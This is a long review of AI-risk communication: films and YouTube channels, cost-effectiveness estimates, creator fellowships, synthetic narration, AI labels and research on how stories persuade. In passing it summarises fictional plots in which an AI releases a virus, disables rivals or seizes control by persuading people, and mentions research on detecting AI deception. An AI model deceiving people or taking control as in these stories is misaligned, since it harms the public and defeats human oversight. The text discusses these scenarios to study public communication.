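In 2026 it chose the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for its third film. The book has a fictional scenario at its centre, although Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 against reasoning from fiction. The film dramatises the scenario, sets out the book's argument and says where the presenters disagree with it. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and Bill Foster, a sitting member of the US Congress.

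This addresses Reardon's complaint but makes the film harder to follow. One forum commenter thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whom it was for and whether anyone had tested it on viewers. Another, who liked the production, couldn't tell why the AI in the story released a virus or how it stopped its competitors. If a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum can't follow these parts of the story, a newcomer probably can't either.

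### What a minute of attention costs

Donors who pay for such films want to compare them. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common unit, the quality-adjusted viewer minute. The starting point is the number of views, multiplied by the length of the video and by the share of it that people watch on average. Three weights then adjust the result:

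- **Audience.** A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1. Someone with more influence or talent counts for more.
- **Fidelity.** This is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. It reflects how well the message comes across and how important it is.
- **Alignment.** This runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how close the message is to the one the donor wants people to hear.

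If a 20-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average, it produces about 660,000 viewer minutes, or 66 per dollar. With weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, the result is 99 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. If the donor changes only the audience weight, raising it to 12, the result is 297. Chen and Abramovitch put good channels at 150 to 300, so that one judgement would move the video from well below the range to near the top of it. They actually gave Miles's audience a 12 and that of Rational Animations, a channel of animated films, a 4.

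Abramovitch set Miles's weight after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people told Abramovitch they work in the field because of Miles's videos. But Abramovitch had found nearly all of the 50 at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a local social evening. He said the weight roughly represents the people he most wants to reach, such as those who could go into technical research. A donor who wanted to reach ministers would need different weights and might rank the channels differently.

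The creator of The Inside View, a channel with interviews and short clips, disputed his score in the comments. He calculated 389 minutes per dollar for his TikTok clips instead of 18, because he had more viewing time and lower costs than the estimate assumed. When Abramovitch insisted on counting unpaid work as a cost, the creator got 160 before weighting. He also thought the combined weight for his YouTube videos should be 2.7 rather than 0.2. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but he supported it with advertising rates and data about his viewers. The other side had an interest too, because Chen's organisation, Manifund, helps to fund such videos and was considering a fellowship for their makers.

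Part of the conclusion holds without the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimate that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. 80,000 Hours' first film got more than 500 viewer minutes per dollar and its second about 145, going by its own figures and including production costs. However, these are averages for films that succeeded. A donor who pays for a new channel may get closer to ControlAI's 8,000 views.

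80,000 Hours guesses that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to belong to its target audience and probably pay less attention. On the lowest guess, the equivalent of one reading hour cost about $33 with the first film and well over $100 with the second. The organisation still considers that acceptable compared with its other programmes.

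### Training influencers

People soon used estimates like these to argue for training more creators. Mox advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty people by saying that each dollar spent on AI safety video yields about 120 viewer minutes. The Future of Life Institute, another group that warns of catastrophic AI, has funded 30 projects through a programme it launched in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the application form.

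The Frame Fellowship, which finished an eight-week course in Berkeley in spring 2026, took about a dozen experienced creators, including one who used to make videos about novels. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction. At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, told them that words such as "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to people outside the field. *A Friendly Face* uses that term. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks mainly about AI and work to a mostly female audience. Many of her viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora and might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

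*Plz Don't Kill Us* (Transformer, 2026) describes an experiment that followed in July. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at a Berkeley conference centre for a month and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. The organisers didn't require anyone to mention AI, because they thought creators would be more convincing as themselves. The organisers also wanted to build friendly relationships with people who had large audiences, so that they could call on them later. One organiser hoped the programme would produce more views per dollar than advertising, but the organisers had not yet done a full review when the article appeared.

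Most participants did not have a viral video. One who did, an established science communicator, got more than 6 million views for correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, a topic unrelated to losing control of AI. The most-watched video in the programme's feed was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend. A fashion creator with 1.3 million followers did start posting about AI incidents, which is closer to what the organisers wanted.

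The programme also drew accusations of astroturfing, meaning the use of money to imitate a grassroots movement. One participant conceded that it fitted the technical definition. Organisers said participants were free to argue against worrying about extinction, but the reporter watched hundreds of their videos and never saw one that did. The same charge could apply to wealthy donors on the other side of the debate, who also pay for political campaigns and creator courses. Even so, officials have reason to discount apparent public feeling if they learn that someone trained and housed the people expressing it.

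### Persuading by fear

Spartz told the Frame fellows that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Some people who share his worries about AI object that frightening footage, ominous quotations and a confident presenter would persuade viewers of a false claim just as well as of a true one, so a film's persuasiveness is not evidence that it is right.

A forum reader made this case in detail against a 16-minute introduction to AI risk that others had praised as accurate. The film cited a study as finding that AI deception can be undetectable, although researchers had since detected deception in those models with a fairly simple technique. It presented a 70% chance of extinction as the estimate of two chatbots. When a newer model gave a lower figure, the filmmakers also quoted its answer to a prompt asking it to be completely honest, blunt and realistic. The reader suspected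 that the filmmakers had chosen their prompts to get frightening replies.

The usual reply is that anyone who addresses the public has to give up some precision to be heard. The reader accepted this, and admitted that their own more careful introduction had not spread widely. But the need to be heard only justifies leaving things out, such as a study's qualifications, which would make viewers switch off. A chatbot's guess about extinction isn't a simplified version of any evidence, and the film would have lost little without it.

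AI in Context is more careful, but the objection partly applies to it. The team lists emotional weight and "credibility signals" among the reasons for its success. In the first minutes of the MechaHitler film, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10% to 20%, and viewers don't hear how he arrived at that figure. But the team publishes a transcript and a long list of sources, so viewers can check the account of what Grok did. Fear can also put people off. One forum member who showed the AI 2027 film to acquaintances reported that they dismissed the channel as more hype and doom.

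### Officials in the audience

These view counts don't measure how many different people watched. Green urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice so that YouTube would recommend it more widely. 80,000 Hours asked forum readers to like, share and comment for the same reason, so likes and comments are a poor guide to what ordinary viewers thought. They also don't measure understanding, since someone can praise the lighting without following the argument, as at least one commenter may have done.

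For policy audiences, the missing information about who watched matters more than the totals. Chen and Abramovitch suggest that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a weight as high as a billion. If the president watched a third of the 20-minute video in the example above, that view would count 10,000 times as much as the other 100,000 views together, at a weight of 1 each. The figure is deliberately extreme, but even with a far smaller one, a film's value to someone who wants to change policy could depend on a few unidentified viewers.

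80,000 Hours's evidence on this point is anecdotal. Its retrospective mentions an unnamed person who interviews "important people" and said that AI 2027 was the one thing that had cut through. Foster's interview shows that a congressman gave the channel some of his time as a contributor, but not whether any film had influenced him. When a commenter who works on evaluating animal charities asked what the team was trying to achieve, its head replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and did not know how much impact it was having.

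Platforms give creators some information about their viewers. The Inside View's creator reported that a third of his TikTok audience was in the United States and that 88% was over 25. These figures don't distinguish a congressional aide from any other American viewer over 25.

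## Using an AI voice as narrator

A speech-synthesis system narrates the YouTube film *Agentic Mess*. AI Safety Camp mentions this in one sentence of its summary but gives no reason for it. Under the LessWrong post by von Wendt and colleagues, the commenter who loved the film added, "I'm impressed by the AI voice!" Nobody else there mentioned it. One enthusiast's compliment is weak evidence, but researchers in education and health have tested synthetic narration much more carefully, and some of their findings apply to a film about AI risk.

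### From script to finished film

The script has to suit listeners before it is narrated. *Agentic Mess* contains a link to an example and a reference to "fig. 1", which are useless to someone who is only listening. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process used to make lessons for Japanese high-school pupils. A language model drafted the slides and the narration for each one, with short sentences, punctuation where the voice should pause, and phonetic spellings for difficult characters. A teacher checked the results and, over two lessons, asked for changes twelve times. One draft broke off mid-sentence, and the material also contained a contradiction.

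The producer then needs a voice, which can be ready-made or generated from a description. Kumoi and colleagues used a ready-made voice and gave the system written instructions to speak clearly, like a teacher. Duke University's *elevenlabs voice generation* (2026) gives the example of creating a young man's voice. The open questions include whether he should have a slight New York accent and whether some "breathiness and grit" would make him sound less like an AI.

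Another option is to clone a real person's voice. Gavoille, Subtil and Nourredine (2026), in *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses*, trained a commercial system on half an hour of a French lecturer's speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a quicker method that needed only about four minutes of speech from each of 40 speakers.

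The system usually produces the narration in pieces. An editor puts them in order, adds pauses and matches them to the pictures, which may be slides, drawings, film clips or an avatar (an artificial presenter whose lips move with the words). The editor has to listen closely because the voice can change slightly from one piece to the next. Kumoi and colleagues' pupils complained about these changes. Finally, the makers decide where to disclose that the narrator is an AI. They can do so in the opening words, on screen, or in the description under the video, which many viewers won't read.

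### What it saves

In a study by Gavoille and colleagues, a teacher spent an average of 35 minutes producing a recorded soundtrack for a lecture of about ten minutes, and 22.5 minutes producing one with a cloned voice. Cloning took about a third less time, but that figure doesn't seem to include the half-hour voice sample it required. Over the teacher's four lectures, cloning saved 50 minutes, or 20 if the sample is counted. A longer series would save more, because the sample only has to be recorded once.

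Filming was only a small part of the work on 80,000 Hours' films, so a synthetic narrator would not have sped up production much. The time saved matters more to unpaid volunteers who have no studio and nobody who reads aloud well.

Easier corrections are probably the better reason to use an AI voice. Times Higher Education recommends voice cloning to universities partly because course material goes out of date and lecturers sometimes change during production. Makers of films about AI risk have a similar problem when a critic finds a mistake after the recording. With an AI narrator, they can rewrite a disputed sentence and generate it again without calling a speaker back.

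An AI voice also makes translation easier. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes online courses in which a synthetic copy of the lecturer speaks several languages, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements. The same technique makes impersonation easier. Von Wendt already makes videos in German, and a team like his could use the same pictures for a German and an English film. Someone who knows the subject would still have to check the translation, because a wrong word for "alignment" would spoil the explanation even if the voice were good.

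Synthetic voices have also become much harder to recognise. In earlier studies, listeners could generally tell them from human ones, though with some artificial voices they did little better than guessing. In October 2024, Lavan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 50 people in Britain who heard 40 human and 40 artificial voices. The voice clones sounded as real as the human speakers, and listeners had difficulty telling them apart. However, each voice spoke only one sentence, whereas a film gives its audience far longer to notice something odd. The researchers had also removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings.

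### Understanding the narration

Researchers who study teaching with words and pictures used to advise against synthetic narrators. The "voice effect" is the claim that people learn better from a recorded human voice with a standard accent. Experiments in the early and mid-2000s largely supported this claim. The usual explanation is that listeners make more effort when they feel a person is talking to them.

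Craig and Schroeder suspected that the software of the time was to blame. In 2017, according to *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans*, they compared a human voice, a modern synthetic voice and the program from the original studies. Listeners found the old program less credible and less helpful for learning than the other two. The modern voice did about as well as the human one on both points, but listeners found the human more engaging. In *Text-to-Speech Software and Learning* (2019), the two researchers repeated the comparison without a character on screen, which is closer to a narrated film, and again found no significant difference between the modern and human voices in most respects, including learning.

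In a more recent test, Gavoille and colleagues randomly assigned 88 medical students to lectures narrated by either the teacher's recorded voice or a clone of it. They used identical slides and scripts and did not tell the students that the study was about sound. The 64 students who watched enough to be included in the analysis scored an average of 51.2 out of 100 with the clone and 51.8 with the recording.

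When students had to apply what they had learned to a new research article, they scored lower with the clone (47.0) than with the recording (51.5). Chance could explain this gap, and the clone group did slightly better on plain knowledge questions. But a legislator who watches a failure story needs to recognise the same danger in a real product or bill, which is more like the application test.

In a study by Kumoi and colleagues, 245 pupils rated synthetic and recorded narration about equally. But the ratings reflected the pupils' own judgment of their experience, and the lessons differed in content and length. Kumoi and colleagues cite a better-controlled experiment in which Deng and colleagues showed 126 undergraduates either a real or an AI-generated instructor, with either a human or a synthetic voice. The voice had no direct effect on motivation or memory. The AI-generated instructors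 seemed less human, which lowered the students' motivation, and this in turn reduced how much they remembered.

An artificial face may therefore do more harm than an artificial voice, though findings differ. Media and Learning's *When AI took over my teaching videos* reports an experiment in which 447 people watched two human-made and two AI-generated videos. They enjoyed the AI-generated ones less but learned just as much from them.

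Some researchers still find an advantage for human voices. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice* cites an experiment in which students in a programming course learned more from a human voice. In *Real or Virtual?* (2025), a human voice combined with a human appearance gave the best results, but the study had only 36 participants. Judging by the larger experiments, an AI voice is unlikely to reduce understanding much, at least when the voice is modern and the text is a lecture.

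A story with dialogue is harder to voice. In one of Kumoi and colleagues' lessons, an expert and a novice talked to each other, each with a synthetic voice. Pupils felt more confident that they had understood it than with a single speaker, but they rated the sound lower and had to make more effort to follow. *Agentic Mess* is nearly all narration, so one even voice suits it fairly well. *A Friendly Face* has executives quarrelling, so a film of it would need several voices that stayed recognisable and could sound frightened or angry.

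### Trusting the voice

People can understand a narrator and still not trust it. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* compared a poor synthetic voice, a good one and a human one. Voice quality did not significantly affect learning, but it did affect trust. Listeners had the best opinion of the human speaker, followed closely by the good synthetic voice.

Listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues rated some artificial voices as more trustworthy than human ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The artificial voices also sounded more dominant. The listeners gave these ratings before they learned that any of the voices were artificial, so the result doesn't show how viewers would judge a narrator they know to be an AI.

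Most of these studies measure what listeners think of a voice, but *Voice and Choice* (Maxim, Cooks and colleagues, 2025) examines something closer to persuasion. In the study, 313 Black American adults who were overdue for bowel cancer screening watched an animated health assistant for about six and a half minutes. The assistant spoke with a human voice, the closest match among 37 synthetic voices, or a faster and deeper version of that match.

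Maxim and colleagues found that people were equally willing to get screened whether they heard a human voice or a matching synthetic one. They tested for equivalence directly, counting the voices as equivalent only if the difference was within 0.2 on a five-point scale, which is better evidence than failing to find a difference. However, a human doctor had introduced the assistant on video, so some of the trust may have been in him.

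The faster, deeper voice did not make people more willing, but it did make them rate the same words as slightly more accurate, at 4.19 out of 5 instead of 4.05. The effect is tiny, but it should make producers uneasy, because it means they can make a claim seem better founded by changing only the voice.

### Text or film

*Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which people judged someone they disagreed with as warmer and more sophisticated when they heard the opinion than when they read it. Sound alone worked as well as video. Preliminary data from one of the experiments suggested that speech was also more persuasive than text. If these results hold for synthetic speech, an audio version of an existing written story could provide much of the benefit without any pictures. But the speakers in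 the experiments were people expressing their own views, which a synthetic narrator doesn't have.

*Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (Li, Barry and Cukurova, 2024) compared text and video with 500 adults. Participants preferred video and reacted similarly to AI-made and human-made versions. That preference may get an official's aide to start a video, but it doesn't mean the aide will find the argument more convincing. An aide can also skim a written story in two minutes and copy a paragraph into a briefing, which is harder to do with a video.

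### Knowing that the narrator is an AI

Film-makers may worry that disclosing the use of an AI voice will ruin a video's effect on viewers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested disclosure with written arguments. They asked 1,601 Americans about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and then had them read an AI-written message in favour of it. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

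Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance, and practically the same with the AI label as with no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so people had not simply ignored the labels.

Older participants were an exception, as the AI label reduced the effect on them by about three points compared with the human label. Many legislators are older too. The result comes from one of several subgroup comparisons, so it may not hold up in another sample.

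These were short texts without a plot, which people read silently. In their preprint, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) explain that the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, whereas people describe human-written appeals as more likely to contain vivid imagery and personal stories. They expect a label to do more damage when an AI imitates that human style, as it does when it tells a failure story in a lifelike voice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, but mainly because it could supply more information in a typed conversation, which a fixed narration can't do.

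*Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labeling AI-generated images slightly reduced belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. The effect of a label probably differs between pictures and written arguments because people can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a picture serves as evidence that something happened. *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share them.

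This should matter little for a failure story, because a label that stops viewers from taking generated footage of looted supermarkets for news only prevents a misunderstanding. *Agentic Mess* opens with real products, though, and viewers who know that the narrator is an AI may doubt those as well. The makers could solve this by saying which parts are real. Gallegos and colleagues also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, so hiding from European officials that the narrator is an AI could raise a legal question as well as an ethical one.

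### An AI that tells of an AI catastrophe

An AI narrator suits the plot of *Agentic Mess*, in which an agent gains control by persuading desperate people to accept its help. A viewer who learns at the end that the reassuring narrator was also an AI has been harmlessly deceived in the same way. But the reveal works only if the viewer hadn't already noticed, and it was probably more striking in 2023. Synthetic voices now read advertisements, audiobooks and customer-service messages, so many people would be unmoved by the reveal.

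An official might also conclude that the film was made cheaply, or that nobody wanted to narrate it. Politicians have particular reason to be wary of AI voices, because four minutes of recordings can be enough to clone a voice and most politicians have given far longer speeches in public. Opponents could also easily accuse a film of hypocrisy if it warns about manipulative machines but hides that its narrator is an AI.

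Average results are of limited help when the audience is a single committee chair, because a campaigner who annoys the chair may not get another meeting. One of Gavoille and colleagues' students recognised the voice as AI-generated and was markedly unhappy about it. Of the students who heard the cloned voice, 11% found it unpleasant, compared with 1% for the recording, though this difference could be due to chance.

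None of these experiments tested an AI-narrated film about AI risk, and none specifically recruited legislators or officials. Their participants were pupils, students, adults overdue for cancer screening and members of the public. The choice of narrator for a policy audience is therefore a matter of judgement. A synthetic voice seems sensible for drafts, corrections and translations. When officials will be watching, the makers would do better to say at the start that the story is fiction and the narrator is an AI, and to have a person introduce the film, as the doctor did in Maxim and colleagues' study. That person can also stay to answer questions.

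## How a story changes what a reader feels and thinks

Psychologists have several explanations of how a story persuades, and four apply to failure stories. The reader may become absorbed in the plot, the risk may feel closer, the risk may become easier to picture, or one person's fate may move the reader more than a death toll would. Few researchers have tested these explanations with AI risks, so some of the best evidence comes from experiments on science funding, satellites and the climate.

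### Absorption in the plot

Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a mixture of mental images, emotion and focused attention, and introduces a questionnaire to measure it. In a shorter version, readers report whether they could picture the events, how involved they felt, whether they wanted to know what came next, and whether the story affected them emotionally.

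The theory predicts that absorbed readers will move towards the beliefs a story implies, partly because people following a plot are less inclined to argue with it. Green and Appel (2024) include this reduced resistance among the processes that may result from transportation. In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its main characters. This result alone doesn't show that absorption changed their beliefs, because people may also become absorbed more easily in a story they already agree with.

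A story probably works better if readers find it believable. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 students read about a gay man's visit to his college fraternity's reunion, and the more absorbed students also found the story more realistic. So an official who wonders where the government is during the blackouts in *Agentic Mess* may argue with everything that follows.

On average, stories have a small persuasive effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of dozens of studies. Exposure to a story correlated with agreement with it at 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. If about half the people in each study got the story, these correlations correspond to differences of roughly 0.35 and 0.39 SD. The correlation for behaviour was higher, at 0.23, but came from only five studies. Whether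 a story was fiction or fact made no consistent difference.

Health research has found smaller effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, and reports an average correlation of 0.063 between the use of stories and persuasion, or about 0.13 SD. The effect was significant for stories in audio and video but not in print. This gives some support for turning forum posts into films, although the printed and filmed stories may have differed in other ways. Comparing stories with statistics is a harder test, and on average those comparisons show almost no difference in persuasion.

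### Making a distant risk feel close

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Loss of control to AI feels remote to most people in nearly all of these ways, because it lies in the future, they think it unlikely, and they imagine it starting in a laboratory they will never visit. People tend to think about distant events in general terms and about close ones in concrete detail. According to the theory of psychological distance, a story set next year in the reader's own town should make the risk feel more real and so make the reader keener to prevent it.

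*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It argues that people can't connect stories of extinction with their own lives, and that this helps explain why campaigns based on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. There could be many other reasons, though, including that people disagree with the campaigners.

Researchers measure closeness by asking people, for instance, how clearly they can imagine an event affecting them personally. It is much less certain that closeness leads to action. Most tests of this have been about climate change, and *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as highly inconsistent. People who feel that climate change is close generally do more about it, but some studies find no link or even the reverse. Researchers also measure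 distance in different ways. Many people already see climate change as real and present, so a story can do little to make it feel closer to them.

### Vividness and the single victim

A vivid text makes events easy to picture. If vividness increases concern, a description of a nurse looking for a working telephone should worry readers more than a sentence about disrupted communications, even though both concern the same failure. Researchers can ask readers to rate how vivid a text is, then check whether higher ratings go with greater concern.

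The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one described person than to a number of people. Researchers test it by giving some people a text about one victim and others a text about many, and comparing their concern or donations. Vividness may be part of the explanation, because a description of one person usually includes details such as their face, job and family. These details can give a text about one person a stronger effect even if the number of victims makes no difference.

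Realistic pictures are a risky way to make a story vivid. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* describes an experiment with 552 people in which realistic AI-made pictures of disasters aroused much stronger fear, sadness, guilt and despair than less realistic ones. People who felt these emotions more strongly were also more willing to make sacrifices for the climate. But the realistic pictures lowered support when viewers suspected that they were artificial. This is a problem for anyone who wants to show looted supermarkets in a film about AI, because an honest label tells viewers outright that the pictures are artificial. Drawings may be safer because viewers don't mistake them for a record of real events.

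### One victim of AI, or many

Ward, Noetel and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested the identifiable victim effect with AI risks. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each and measured their concern about AI risks before and after. The stories covered topics such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the team edited the versions to match in length and tone.

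Concern rose after all the stories, and it rose more after those with a single victim. The difference was 0.06 points on the team's measure (p = 0.016). If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 0.1 SD, a very small effect. The general rise in concern is harder to interpret because everyone read a story about AI. Without a comparison group, people might have reported more concern simply because the researchers asked twice.

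The team attributes the advantage of the single victim to vividness. In its mediation analysis, readers' ratings of vividness account for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and the remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Readers' sense that the risk was controllable contributed almost nothing.

One figure caption in the team's forum post reverses this, describing the single-victim stories as less vivid than the statistical ones. The caption is almost certainly wrong. In the analysis, the statistical stories have the higher code number and a negative indirect effect through vividness, so if more vivid stories go with more concern, the statistical ones must have been less vivid. The caption could be right only if vividness made people less concerned, which would contradict the post's conclusion. The caption also numbers the two groups differently from the analysis, so somebody may have mixed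 up the codes.

Even with the direction settled, the analysis doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern. The team varied only the victim, and readers rated the vividness themselves. A reader alarmed for another reason, perhaps because a relative had fallen for a deepfake, might also have rated the story as vivid. When a commenter asked whether the team had used causal mediation analysis, the reply confirmed only that the data and code were public.

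The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. This is one encouraging sign for fiction, but a nerve agent is frightening in any story, so we can't tell from a single example whether the fictional setting or the subject made it compelling.

A LessWrong reader doubted that the findings apply to existential risk, and suspected that stories about it backfire when they become too specific. The study can't settle this. A deepfake victim is a plausible person in a familiar kind of trouble, and readers can feel sorry for her without accepting an argument with several steps about training and hidden aims. A writer can also invent a victim of an existential catastrophe, but she would be one of billions who die in the story, and readers might wonder why they should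 care about her in particular.

The study measured only concern. Another commenter pointed out that concern is a good goal only if people also understand something true. The two versions of a story and the headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* don't show whether a reader who becomes more worried could explain how deceptive alignment arises.

### The As-If Machine

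Nearly all stories are about somebody else, but *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write one about themselves. It uses four AI agents, which are language models with separate tasks. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances and routines. The first agent uses the answers to write an opening in which something goes wrong on an ordinary day, the second predicts how this would affect the participant, and the third combines the two into a plot. The participant sees only the opening and continues the story. Whenever they pause, the fourth agent suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

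In early tests, people objected when the system described their feelings for them, so the researchers instructed it to describe only events. In the final stories, the AI supplied most of the physical detail, while the participants wrote "I" more often and expressed more worry. Participants accepted 4,068 of the AI's 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more AI text were no more affected than the rest.

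The researchers ran two randomised trials with American adults. The first, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants and was about science funding. Those who used the system spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a specialist, caused by cuts to grants for specialist training. The second, in August, had 894 participants and was about satellite security. Those who used the system wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack that disrupted their daily lives.

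Each trial had two control groups. One read a fixed story on the same subject. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and the satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about the everyday consequences of an attack. The other group used the same writing system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. Comparison with the first group shows whether writing about oneself does more than reading an ordinary text, and comparison with the second shows whether people respond merely to the pleasure or novelty of writing with an AI.

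The table gives the advantage of the As-If Machine over each control group in SD, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the fixed story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes, against the fixed story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
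| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The gains in closeness are almost the same in both trials, which is unusual for two such different subjects. Compared with the fixed story, the gain in policy attitudes is more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. The science funding gain compared with unrelated writing could be due to chance.

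Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite cybersecurity. Over two years, 493 stories in a large archive of American news mentioned science funding, while 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of people's views on science funding, and more participants in that trial said they had made up their minds beforehand. The explanation is sensible, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were.

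Part of the difference may be due to the questions. The first trial measured attitudes with only two items, one on how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about future cuts gives people little reason to change that answer, and the average was practically the same for participants who had written about their own medical care and those who had written about celebrities. The second trial had seven items, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who had reduced funding for satellite security. On a scale of 0 to 100, users of the system averaged 72 on that item, compared with 62 for readers of the fixed story.

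The fixed texts are the closer comparison for failure stories, because most people will read or watch a failure story rather than write one. People who read the fixed story felt about 0.44 SD closer to the issue of science funding than those who did unrelated writing, and about 0.51 SD closer to satellite security. Yet their policy attitudes were 0.07 SD less favourable in the first trial and 0.12 SD more favourable in the second, and chance could explain both differences. These figures are rough calculations from the researchers' averages, and the comparison isn't clean because reading and writing are different tasks. Still, an ordinary story that makes a risk feel considerably closer may hardly change what people want done about it.

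### Does closeness change minds?

The researchers also asked whether people became more supportive because the risk felt closer. They multiplied the system's effect on closeness by the strength of the link between closeness and attitudes. By this estimate, closeness accounts for 0.24 SD of the 0.54 SD gain over the fixed story for satellites. For science funding, it accounts for 0.17 SD, slightly more than the entire gain.

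These figures don't establish cause. The researchers assigned people to tasks at random, which is why the totals in the table are reliable, but they could not assign anyone to feel close to an issue. A delivery driver who depends on satellite navigation may feel close to the subject and favour more spending on it, whatever story she wrote. Participants also answered the questions on closeness and attitudes in one sitting, so their attitudes may have influenced how close they felt. Someone who has come to think that satellite security deserves more money may call it relevant to his life for that reason.

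Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the result away. It would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes in the first trial, and about 0.6 in the second. A weak one is therefore not enough, but the calculation doesn't show which of the two outcomes affects the other.

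According to the model, the science-funding story should have improved attitudes by 0.33 SD through closeness, compared with unrelated writing, but the actual gain was only 0.10 SD. Either something else lowered attitudes by 0.23 SD, or the model overestimates the effect of closeness. A better test would give everyone the same plot and vary only how close it is to the reader, for instance by setting the hospital in either the reader's town or another country.

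Transportation, or absorption in the story, played a surprisingly small role in these trials. Once closeness was accounted for, the As-If Machine did not make people more absorbed than the fixed stories did. But the researchers assumed that closeness leads to absorption rather than the reverse, and they measured both after the task, so transportation may matter more than they estimated.

### Details that help and details that hurt

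Participants' comments show why a specific story is not always more convincing. In the first trial, the 14-month wait for a doctor was both the second most praised detail and the second most criticised. In the satellite trial, the most common criticism was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still changed more in that trial, so an objection to the plot doesn't necessarily cancel its effect. Added details also make the whole plot less probable, because they all have to come true together.

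Some participants focused so much on their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy. In the first trial, about 13% of the critical comments were of this kind. In the second, about 17% complained that the story showed the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how a policy could have prevented it. A failure story can have the same weakness and leave a frightened reader with little idea what to ask a minister for. *A Friendly Face* avoids this because its argument over the launch shows the reader which decision a law might have changed.

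People who disliked AI responded to the As-If Machine about as much as those who liked it. A campaigner might therefore want to use it to warn about losing control of AI, and anyone can adapt the program for free. But it could make an invented danger feel as close as a real one. The researchers disclosed the general scenario in advance, but a less scrupulous user could leave that out.

### Letters from 2050

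The trial by Powdthavee and colleagues shows that a personal story can move people emotionally without changing what they support. They gave each of 1,654 American parents one of three texts about the climate in 2050: a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger living in that year, or a letter that appeared to come from their own grown-up child, based on the child's name, age, gender and location. Every text described one future in which society acted on climate change and one in which it did not.

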